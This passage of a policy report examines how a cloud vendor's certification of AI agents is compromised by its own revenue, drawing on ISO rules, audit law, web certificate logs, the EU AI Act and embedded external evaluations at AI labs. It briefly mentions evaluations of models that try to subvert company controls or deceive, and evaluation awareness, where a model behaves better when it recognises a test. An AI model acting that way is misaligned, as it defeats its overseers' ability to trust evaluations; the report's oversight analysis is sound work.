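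A separate division would not be enough for certification itself. Under ISO/IEC 17065, no part of the legal entity that contains the certifier, and no company the certifier controls, may design, manufacture, install, distribute or maintain a product that the certifier certifies. A similar rule covers services. These rules prevent Dunmore from certifying its own 30 agents, and probably the agents in its marketplace too, if running a marketplace counts as distribution. Hosting is less clear, since the standard's 2012 text doesn't mention cloud computing. A vendor that keeps an agent running may be maintaining a product or providing a service, or it may only be renting out computers.

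A certifier may not sell consultancy to its clients either. European Accreditation explains that the ban covers taking part in the design, manufacture, installation, maintenance or distribution of the product. A certifier may do other business with clients after an assessment of the risk to its impartiality. If hosting counted as other business, Dunmore could certify agents on its own runtime once it had shown how it controlled the risk.

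ISO rules also bar certifiers from suggesting that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper for clients who use a particular consultancy. Microsoft's automated evidence tool similarly makes certification easier for developers who use Azure. The ISO rule wouldn't apply, because Azure isn't a consultancy, but the reason for the rule still does, because the client gets an easier review by buying from a company with a tie to the certifier.

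ISO is revising the certification standard, and the German standards institute DIN (2026) invited comments on a final draft until October 28. Judging by iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012/prA1* (2025), an earlier draft mostly updated terminology and risk management, so the limits on a certifier's other business may well remain.

### A separate company with the same owner

Dunmore could avoid the same-entity rule by moving certification into a subsidiary. ISO/IEC 17065 does not cover a certifier's parent company in the same way as it covers companies the certifier controls. The subsidiary could apparently certify Dunmore's agents, as long as the relationship did not compromise its impartiality. Its managers and decision-makers would have to stay out of Dunmore's business, and Dunmore's staff could not manage the subsidiary or take part in its decisions.

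Other rules are stricter. *Management of impartiality*, guidance from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, which deals with measuring instruments, gives certification for a company that owns the certifier as an example of an unacceptable threat to impartiality. A type A inspection body cannot share an owner with a company that makes or supplies the product it inspects, unless the owner cannot influence the results.

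Moving certification into a separate subsidiary gives reviewers their own employer and makes informal interference easier to spot, but the owner still has the same financial interest in the result. If Dunmore's subsidiary refuses to certify an agent worth $300,000 to Dunmore, Dunmore loses that money just as it would if it employed the reviewers directly.

Moving certification into a subsidiary could make approval more lenient if it shielded Dunmore from compensation claims. In the threshold model, the vendor paid for 2% of the harm and approved any agent with less than a 37.5% chance of causing it. If a subsidiary with few assets took over that liability, and Dunmore still influenced its decisions, the threshold would rise to 50% ($300,000 / $600,000). The new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 partly addresses this problem by requiring inspection bodies to analyse their possible liabilities and set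 insurance or reserves to match.

European energy law has rules for a similar conflict of interest. A company that owns a power grid and also sells electricity has a reason to obstruct rival suppliers, so in 2009 the EU adopted three models of separation. Under ownership unbundling, a company that produces or supplies energy cannot control the grid. Under the independent system operator model, it may keep the grid, but another company must run it. Under the independent transmission operator model, the company may keep both businesses, but the grid must be in a subsidiary with its own staff, premises and computer systems.

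That last arrangement has strict rules on people because it leaves ownership unchanged. Most of the subsidiary's senior managers must have held no position in the rest of the group for three years before their appointment, and they cannot join it for four years after leaving. The national regulator can object when the group appoints or dismisses them. Dunmore could copy these rules, but it would need an outside authority to take the regulator's place.

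### Separate ownership

If Dunmore sold the certifier, it would give up its claim on the certifier's profits and its power to appoint directors, but the certifier could still depend on Dunmore for income. If 80% of the certifier's work came through Dunmore's marketplace, a threat from Dunmore to use another certifier might influence it as much as an order from a parent company.

American auditing has similar limits. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work, and in a review of the collapse the Congressional Research Service (2002) asked whether the consulting had compromised Andersen's independence. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107–204*, 2002), which bars audit firms from selling their audit clients eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuation and the design of financial computer systems.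 Firms may provide other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves in advance, and they can still sell consulting to companies they don't audit. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that companies continue to hire and fire their own auditors, so although the Act reduced what auditors earn from consulting for their clients, they still depend on those clients for audit fees.

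A similar rule for agents would forbid Dunmore to certify any agent that it hosts, sells or competes with. It could still review agents on other clouds. Hosting income would then no longer affect its decisions, but Dunmore might be too harsh on its rivals' customers, or two vendors might be too lenient with each other's customers. An audit firm has less reason to do either, since the companies it audits are not usually its competitors.

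### The arrangements at each step

The table shows one way for Dunmore to carry out each measure. Each row adds to or replaces the arrangements in the rows above it.

| Measure | Board and budget | Appointment and dismissal | Data access | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Dunmore publishes its income from each certified agent | No change | No change | The same team reconsiders |
| Separate pay and reporting | The board's audit committee sets the budget | The committee appoints the head; sales managers have no say over reviewers | No change | Someone who did not review the agent decides |
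| Information barriers | Budget papers leave out income from particular agents | Reviewers wait a year before moving to sales or agent development | Reviewers see agents' logs but not their revenue; other staff cannot see developers' evidence | Sales staff may not contact whoever hears the appeal |
| Separate unit | Three-year budget; a committee of buyers, developers and experts reviews any cut | Dismissing the head requires written reasons and the committee's consent | A standing right to logs from certified agents | A panel with a majority from outside Dunmore |
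| Separate company | Own board, mostly people with no Dunmore job in the past three years; own insurance | The company's board decides; an outside authority can object | A contract guarantees access | The panel's decisions bind Dunmore |
| Separate ownership | No Dunmore shares or directors; a levy on all vendors | Removal of directors only for stated causes, after a hearing | Every vendor provides the same data | A panel independent of vendors and the certifier |

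The committee in the fourth row comes from ISO/IEC 17065, which requires certifiers to have a formal mechanism for protecting impartiality. The committee must have access to all the information it needs, and no single interest can hold a majority on it. If top managers ignore its advice, it can inform the authorities or the accreditation body. Dunmore's committee would therefore have some power, even though it couldn't overrule the chief executive on everything.

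The last row is modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee American auditors. Public companies fund the board in proportion to their market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget. The original law let the SEC remove a board member only after a hearing, for reasons such as wilful abuse of authority or an unjustified failure to enforce the rules. The Supreme Court struck down that limit in 2010 because it shielded the board too much from the president's control, an objection that wouldn't apply to a private certifier. If vendors shared a $14 million certification budget in proportion to their income from agents, one with a quarter of the market would pay $3.5 million, and a single refusal to certify would not change that bill by much.

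Appeals need as much care as budgets, because a process open only to developers can make the programme too lenient even if every appeal is decided correctly. Suppose reviewers wrongly refuse 50 agents and wrongly approve another 50. If developers overturn 40 of the wrong refusals, 10 remain, alongside all 50 wrong approvals. Buyers and people harmed by an agent should therefore also be able to challenge approvals, at every step from disclosure onwards.

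### The argument over full separation

The best-known recent case for separating ownership is *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), by the legal scholar Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan argued that dominant technology platforms should not compete with the businesses that depend on them. A platform that does so can favour its own products and exploit what it learns about rival products. American law once dealt with similar conflicts by restricting what railways, banks and television networks could own. Khan also argued that a clear limit on ownership can be easier to enforce than rules on conduct, because the authorities do not have to detect each act of favouritism.

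That last argument applies well to certification. An outsider can check in an afternoon who owns a certifier, but might need months to find out why an analyst accepted a late document. Many of Boeing's reviewers felt pressured even though they had a procedure for reporting it.

Khan's remedy, though, would make Dunmore choose between running its marketplace and selling its own agents, which are not the businesses that matter most to separate here. Dunmore would then have no agents of its own to approve and no rival developers to hold back, but its certifiers would still be protecting its hosting income. Selling the certification business instead would end Dunmore's ownership of the reviews but leave it free to rank its own agents first in the marketplace. It would also be a much smaller sale, since certification costs Dunmore only $10 million a year.

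The main objection to selling the certification business is that the certifier would lose access to operating data. As the vendor, Dunmore can see how an agent behaves for hundreds of customers at once. If wrong refunds rise after a model update, it might notice the pattern before any one retailer does. An outside certifier would see only the data it received, and customers may not want Dunmore to pass their logs to another company. Dunmore could instead run the certifier's queries on its own systems and return aggregate figures, such as the number of complaints per thousand refunds. The certifier would then have to check that Dunmore was running the queries honestly.

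A vendor can also act faster. Dunmore could stop an agent on its runtime within seconds, whereas an outside certifier can only withdraw the certificate. If customers took three days to respond, the retailer's agent would make about 60 more wrong payments. But Dunmore could avoid this delay by agreeing by contract to stop an agent automatically whenever the certifier sent a signal. A certifier with no hosting income also has less reason to delay the decision itself.

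Separation would also cost more. Suppose a separate certifier needed an extra $4 million a year for offices, lawyers and computer systems, or $2,000 for each of the 2,000 agents it reviewed. In the threshold model, approving an agent with a 20% chance of serious harm cost all parties combined an average of $1 million. Separation would cover its cost if it prevented four such approvals a year, or one for every 500 agents reviewed. If the average loss were $50,000 instead, it would have to prevent 80 a year.

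An outside certifier could also be too strict, as it was in the threshold model. A separately owned certifier therefore needs a budget that doesn't depend on the certification result, and an appeals process open to both developers and buyers.

These objections are reasons to keep the data and the off switch at Dunmore, but much weaker reasons to keep the certification decision there. An outside body could own the scheme, set the requirements and pass marks, and decide whether each agent passed, while Dunmore supplied evidence and carried out suspensions. This resembles the independent system operator in energy law, where an energy group still owns the grid but a separate operator runs it. Outside certification would be most valuable for Dunmore's own agents and their direct competitors, since those reviews can involve all four influences. For a simple check, such as confirming a developer's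 identity, separate pay and reporting lines are probably enough.

None of the three large vendors appears to have adopted or proposed such a separation for certifying agents. Microsoft has partly separated the two by using Claranet, but it keeps the final decision. Under Greenlight, AWS leaves the final approval of an agent to the customer, so it has no comparable certificate to separate. Some specialist certifiers keep certification separate. Normec's *Principles of impartiality and objectivity* commits the group to certifying only through a legal entity that does nothing else. A cloud vendor that made the same commitment would meet the requirement for a separate company, but it would still own the certifier and earn money from the agents the certifier approved.

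## Whether outside checks can replace separation

Dunmore could keep making certification decisions and let outsiders check them. For some claims this would be enough. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying the two numbers, without trusting the person who says so. If buyers could check a certificate as easily, it wouldn't matter who issued it or what the issuer earned from the agent.

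### What Dunmore would have to open up

To check a certification, outsiders would first need the criteria, including the pass mark, which Microsoft keeps secret. Without the pass mark, someone who saw all of a developer's evidence still couldn't tell whether the developer should have passed. Outsiders would also need the test method in enough detail to repeat the test on the same version of the agent, and the evidence from the original test so that they could find out why if their results differed.

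Dunmore would also have to publish failures. If it let developers retake a test as often as they like, an agent with a 10% chance of passing each attempt would have an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A buyer who saw only the pass would greatly overestimate the agent's safety.

Finally, outsiders need a right to re-test agents and publish the results without asking Dunmore each time. Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results, and a similar clause here would prevent this check. The right also helps only if someone uses it, and each buyer has a reason to wait for another to do so, because the tester pays for a re-test but most of the benefit goes to other buyers.

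Publishing the test tasks in advance would let developers tune an agent to pass them. Dunmore could publish the method and last year's tasks, and release the current tasks only after the test.

### Web security certificates

The web already has a certification system in which one company both issues certificates and decides whose certificates are accepted. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the site controls the bank's domain name. To supply this evidence, a certificate authority asks the applicant to do something only the domain's controller can do, such as placing a random code in the domain's public records. It then signs a certificate that links the domain name to the site's cryptographic key. The browser accepts the certificate only if the authority is on its list of trusted authorities.

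Google runs a certificate authority, Google Trust Services, and also decides which certificate authorities Chrome trusts. It could therefore overlook its own authority's mistakes, or remove a rival over minor ones. No rule requires Google to give up either role.

Google does have to follow public rules. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, publishes minimum requirements for checking applicants. Authorities must also pass an outside audit every year, although they choose and pay the auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. An authority that makes a mistake must explain it in a public database run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Google Trust Services files its reports there too, so outsiders can compare how Google treats it and its competitors.

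Google engineers proposed public logs of website certificates as a safeguard after hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011 and issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to come with signed receipts from these logs. At first, one of the logs had to be run by Google. Google dropped that condition in 2022 and now requires receipts from logs run by at least two different operators.

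The logs rely on hash functions, which turn any file into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The log's operator hashes each certificate, hashes the codes in pairs, and repeats this until a single code remains that depends on every certificate in the log. Anyone who has kept that code can detect a later deletion. It is also easy to prove that a particular certificate is in the log, because the checker needs only one code from each level of pairing:

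> codes needed ≈ log₂(number of certificates)

For a billion certificates, that is 30 codes, or less than a kilobyte.

Domain owners check whether certificates are correct, since none of this shows that they are. For example, a bank knows which certificates it asked for, so it can watch the logs and object to any others.

#### The removal of Symantec

In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it during internal testing. Symantec, which had been audited every year, first admitted to 23 such test certificates. After Google found more, Symantec searched again and reported another 164 for other people's domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains.

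In January 2017 an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, used the logs to find more improper certificates. The investigation led to partner companies that issued certificates on Symantec's behalf. That March, Google's Ryan Sleevi wrote that the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading" and said that only 127 were wrong. The larger number included certificates from partners whose checks nobody could vouch for, whether or not each certificate was false.

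Chrome withdrew its trust in stages, and by October 2018 it rejected every certificate from Symantec's old system. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million in cash and a roughly 30% stake in DigiCert.

In January 2017, two months before proposing to punish the certificate authority Symantec, Google announced its own authority, Google Trust Services. It initially served only Google's products, but the timing still looks bad. However, outsiders could check Google's claims by examining the certificates, Symantec could answer in public, and Mozilla adopted a similar timetable for distrusting Symantec's certificates in Firefox.

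The logs could show which certificates existed but not what penalty was appropriate. Google had a lot of discretion over penalties and could be more lenient with its own certificate authority. The main check on this is that websites need certificates that work in every major browser, and Google can't make Firefox or Safari trust a certificate authority. Microsoft's badge for agents has no such check, because only Microsoft decides which agents get it.

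### Why agents are harder to check

Everyone who properly checks whether an applicant controls a domain gets the same yes-or-no answer, but an agent's behaviour depends on the task, the model and the data. Suppose outside testers try the retailer's refund agent on 50 returned orders. If they draw the orders at random from the retailer's records, where 6% of returns are gifts, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one gift, and they will then catch the error if they look up who paid. If they use sample orders in which everyone bought the item for themselves, they will miss the error however many they run. Two groups of testers could get these different results while following the same published method and reporting honestly.

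Rare errors take far more testing to detect than common ones. To be 95% confident that an agent errs less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 tasks in a row without an error. They may have to start again when the developer changes the model.

Outside evaluators also have to test the whole product. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said in October 2026 that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the surrounding software. A weaker model in better software may beat a stronger one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that assessing a complete agent is still expensive.

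*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) compares the systems that agents will need with HTTPS, the web protocol that uses these certificates. It lists certification as one way to attach information about behaviour or other properties to a particular agent, so that anyone dealing with the agent can take it into account. Web technology already handles the attaching well. A signature can prove that Dunmore made a statement about version 4.2 of an agent and that nobody has altered the statement since, but not that the statement is true.

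A certificate could at least list the versions of the model, instructions, tools and rules that Dunmore reviewed, and lapse when any of them changes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend something close to this for audits of leading AI companies. Brundage leads the project from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). They concede that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. A new model would presumably require one and a spelling correction in a greeting wouldn't, but the retailer's one-line refund rule does more damage than many model changes would.

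Web certificate authorities cope with change partly by making certificates expire sooner. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 in 2029. Frequent renewal is practical because website owners can automate it at almost no cost, whereas re-testing an agent seriously takes skilled people and time.

### What agent certifiers can borrow

Tamper-evident logs should carry over best. Dunmore could hash each agent's log every hour and send the resulting code to an outside body. The log contains customers' names and purchases and should stay private, but the code reveals none of that. If Dunmore deleted 600 wrong refunds from the log before giving it to an investigator, the log's code would no longer match the one the outside body holds. Buyers should also be able to export the full log, so they still have the evidence if they fall out with Dunmore or switch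 vendors.

The codes can't expose an action that Dunmore never recorded, but buyers can catch some omissions by comparing the log with someone else's records. If the retailer's bank shows 10,000 refunds and the log shows 9,400, 600 are missing from the log. Other actions, such as reading a customer's file, may leave no trace elsewhere.

Outsiders could also become able to check proofs like those from AWS's Greenlight, within the proofs' assumptions. Finding a proof can take a lot of computing, but checking one is routine, and an outsider can do it with a different program. AWS would have to hand over the rules, the requirement, its assumptions about the tools, and the proof, all in a form that program can read. The buyer would then not need to trust AWS's reasoning, but would still need to know that the gateway enforces those same rules.

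Surprise re-tests would give buyers more information about agents' behaviour. If Dunmore had wrongly approved 5% of its 2,000 agents, testers who re-examined 100 at random would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one of the bad ones, though whether they recognised it would depend on the test. They should work through ordinary customer accounts, partly so that Dunmore can't prepare, and partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does at work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem as evaluation awareness. It did not arise with the chimneys that Gujarat's pollution inspectors tested.

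Dunmore could also copy Gujarat's system, in which assessors are assigned at random and paid from a common pool. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an auditor on a flat fee may fear losing access after an unfavourable finding. They propose funding multi-year audits from a source other than the company under review. But if the pool's assessors decide which agents pass, they have replaced Dunmore as certifier, which is a form of separation. The assessors are an outside check only if Dunmore still makes the decisions and they publish how often they disagree with them.

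### Getting access to the vendor's data

Most of these checks need operating data that Dunmore holds and a tester with a customer account can't see. Testing Zendesk's agent might require help from Zendesk, the cloud vendor and the underlying model's developer.

Two model makers agreed in 2026 to let outside assessors see much more. These assessors study dangers from the companies' own models and do not certify business agents, but they face the same practical difficulty that Dunmore's testers would, because the company being examined controls the evidence.

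#### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have employee-like access. According to EconoTimes, six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

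These terms are better than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR using only the internal version, and Anthropic had the right to block publication. Anthropic made no redactions in that case.

The deeper access revealed information that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found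 it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also did its own study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, with about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's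 judgement.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are rigorous and which are merely friendly. Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks AI companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that producing evidence should come first. The claim "this agent is trustworthy" is also too vague, and no tester could confirm or refute it until somebody said what it meant.

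Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Excluding people with such ties would rule out many of the experts in a small field. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but the comparison doesn't resolve this objection because a bank can't ask its examiner to leave.

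#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a narrower task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the company's controls. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's staff can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes these terms.

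Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves which staff take part, decides on each request for more access, and forbids publication of results about models it uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

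METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down.

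Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

At least one large cloud vendor has also allowed outside scrutiny. Google joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot early in 2026, and each company gave access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot covered risks from agents inside the companies, not Google's business with other firms' agents, but it suggests that secrecy need not rule out outside checks.

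Dunmore could adopt the best term in these agreements, which lets the assessor say publicly what the company withheld and how much that matters. The term would also need a penalty for withholding. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. An agent's certificate could lapse if Dunmore didn't produce the logs within, say, ten days.

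### How much assurance different checks provide

Buyers also need to know how deep an outside check went. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. Their cost estimates for these levels are rough.

| Level | What auditors do | What they can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks, with limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
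| AAL-2 | Spend months on internal records, interviews and repeats of the company's tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitor continuously for years, with authority to examine anything | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
| AAL-4 | Add hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million a year |

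METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2 in depth, although METR was answering one question rather than auditing the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 would be very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 was infeasible for now.

Deep audits are too expensive for most agents. Dunmore spends about $5,000 per review. Auditing all 2,000 agents even at AAL-1 would cost at least $600 million a year. Auditing a refund agent should cost much less than checking for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, but even at a tenth of the lowest AAL-1 price, the total would be $60 million. Auditing only Dunmore's own 30 agents at the full AAL-1 price would cost $9–18 million, about as much as its whole certification programme. A sensible plan would be deep audits for a few high-risk agents, random re-tests for some of the others, and tamper-evident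 logs for all of them.

### Which claims a buyer could check

The next table applies these checks to claims that a vendor might make about an agent.

| Vendor's claim | How an outsider could check it | What the buyer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered this log | Compare it with codes held elsewhere | That the vendor recorded every action |
| No permitted sequence of calls breaks this rule | Run an independent proof checker | That the gateway uses the rule and tools report correctly |
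| This version passed this test | Repeat the test | That the vendor disclosed earlier failures |
| The agent will do your work well | Test it on your own recent tasks | That future tasks will be similar |
| The pass mark is strict enough | Compare harm from agents just above and well above it | The vendor's judgement until enough harm has occurred |
| We suspend profitable agents as fast as others | Compare response times across many incidents | The vendor's motives in the early cases |

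Dunmore could reasonably certify the first three claims itself if it opened its records. The fourth depends mostly on the buyer's own testing. Someone who doesn't profit from the agent still needs to set the pass mark and decide on suspensions, because outsiders can gather evidence about those decisions only after Dunmore has made them and some customers have borne the consequences.

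## Whether regulators can rely on a vendor's certificate

Suppose the retailer also uses an agent to rank job applicants, and a rejected applicant complains that the agent marks down anyone over 50. The agent's developer sends the regulator a certificate from Dunmore, which hosts the agent and takes 3% of its sales. The regulator could accept the certificate as legal proof of compliance and close the case. It could treat the certificate as evidence and weigh it against the complaint and the agent's logs. Or it might already have relied on the certificate by inspecting certified agents less often than others.

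If a certificate counts as legal proof, the certifier must be especially reliable, because nobody checks its findings. If the certificate counts only as evidence, the certifier can be less reliable, but the regulator still needs to know how often Dunmore passes faulty agents. If 10% of agents are faulty and Dunmore passes 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the faulty ones, a certified agent has a 3.6% chance of being faulty. If Dunmore passes 60% of the faulty ones, that chance rises to 6.9%. The regulator can't tell from the certificate which pass rate for faulty agents is right.

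### Legal proof under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives legal force to some certificates, but it sets conditions that Dunmore could not meet. The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. A refund agent would not normally be high-risk, so the Act doesn't require anyone to certify it.

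A few high-risk AI systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation approved by a national authority to assess products under EU law. Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires the body to be independent of the system's provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name (usually the developer). It must also be independent of the provider's competitors and any other "operator" with an economic interest in the system. The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything else that might conflict with their independence of judgement, in particular consultancy.

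Suppose a developer wants Dunmore to certify an agent that recognises known shoplifters on a shop's cameras, and that data protection law allows such an agent. Dunmore offers the agent in its marketplace, which probably makes Dunmore a distributor. The Act counts distributors as operators, and Dunmore's 3% fee is an economic interest. If Dunmore sells a similar agent, it is also a competitor. ISO's certification standard might let Dunmore avoid this conflict by moving its reviewers into a subsidiary. That probably wouldn't satisfy Article 31, since it is hard to see how a subsidiary could be independent of the operator that owns it.

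A vendor that only rented out the servers would be a harder case. The Act's definition of an operator covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, but doesn't mention cloud hosts. The general ban on conflicting activities looks broad enough to cover hosting income, but a vendor could dispute that.

Article 31 also leaves a conflict of interest in place, because developers can choose any notified body that covers their kind of system and they pay for the assessment, much as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Independent assessment has failed in the EU before. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies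 had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. A new medical device law that year required surprise audits at least once every five years.

#### When the developer assesses itself

Under Article 43, most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists don't need assessment by a notified body. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products.

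| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics, where the provider fully applies recognised EU standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | December 2, 2027 |
| Other biometrics | A notified body, or a public authority for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities | December 2, 2027 |
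| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | August 2, 2028 |

The developer of the hiring agent would therefore assess its own product. It would check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compare the agent's technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems, and confirm that its development process and its plan for monitoring the agent match that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the product and register it in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to approve any of this before the agent goes on sale.

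According to the Act's preamble, the EU limited professional certifiers' role at first because they had little experience with AI. The Commission can later extend the notified bodies' role to other listed uses. It looks odd that Dunmore could not act as a notified body for a rival's camera agent but could lawfully declare its own hiring agent compliant. However, a declaration only makes Dunmore legally responsible for its contents. Authorities can demand the documentation, and for a large company, fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

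Dunmore's certificate for someone else's hiring agent has no special status under the Act. The developer could include it in the technical file, where it might help to show that the agent's logs are complete or its servers secure. The Act presumes that a system complies with its requirements insofar as the system follows recognised EU standards, and it gives similar weight to certificates from official EU cybersecurity schemes on the points they cover, but it makes no such presumption for a vendor's own certificate.

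Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the operator to remove the risk, even if the system fully complies. This seems right, because written requirements can miss a danger, as they did with the 737 MAX.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 31 for AI. It has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models, to set up four layers of control:

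1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord calls the outside assessor an "independent external auditor" and says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements.

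Google was the only one of the three large cloud vendors to sign the agreement, along with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Stan reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the agreement, so one of the companies to be audited helped to write the terms of the audit.

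The Accord originally set no deadlines, but in December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each signatory agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by January 31, 2027. It will also aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance. No date applies to the audits. A company could meet both deadlines by hiring its auditor on December 31, a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check.

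#### What "independent" leaves open

The main criticism of the audit commitment is that the Accord doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also doesn't explain who is qualified to assess a developer or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the commitment with assessments of very different quality. In Desai's example, a developer hires a firm to review a narrow set of safety controls, the firm reports favourably, and customers mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. The firm might even have helped design the controls.

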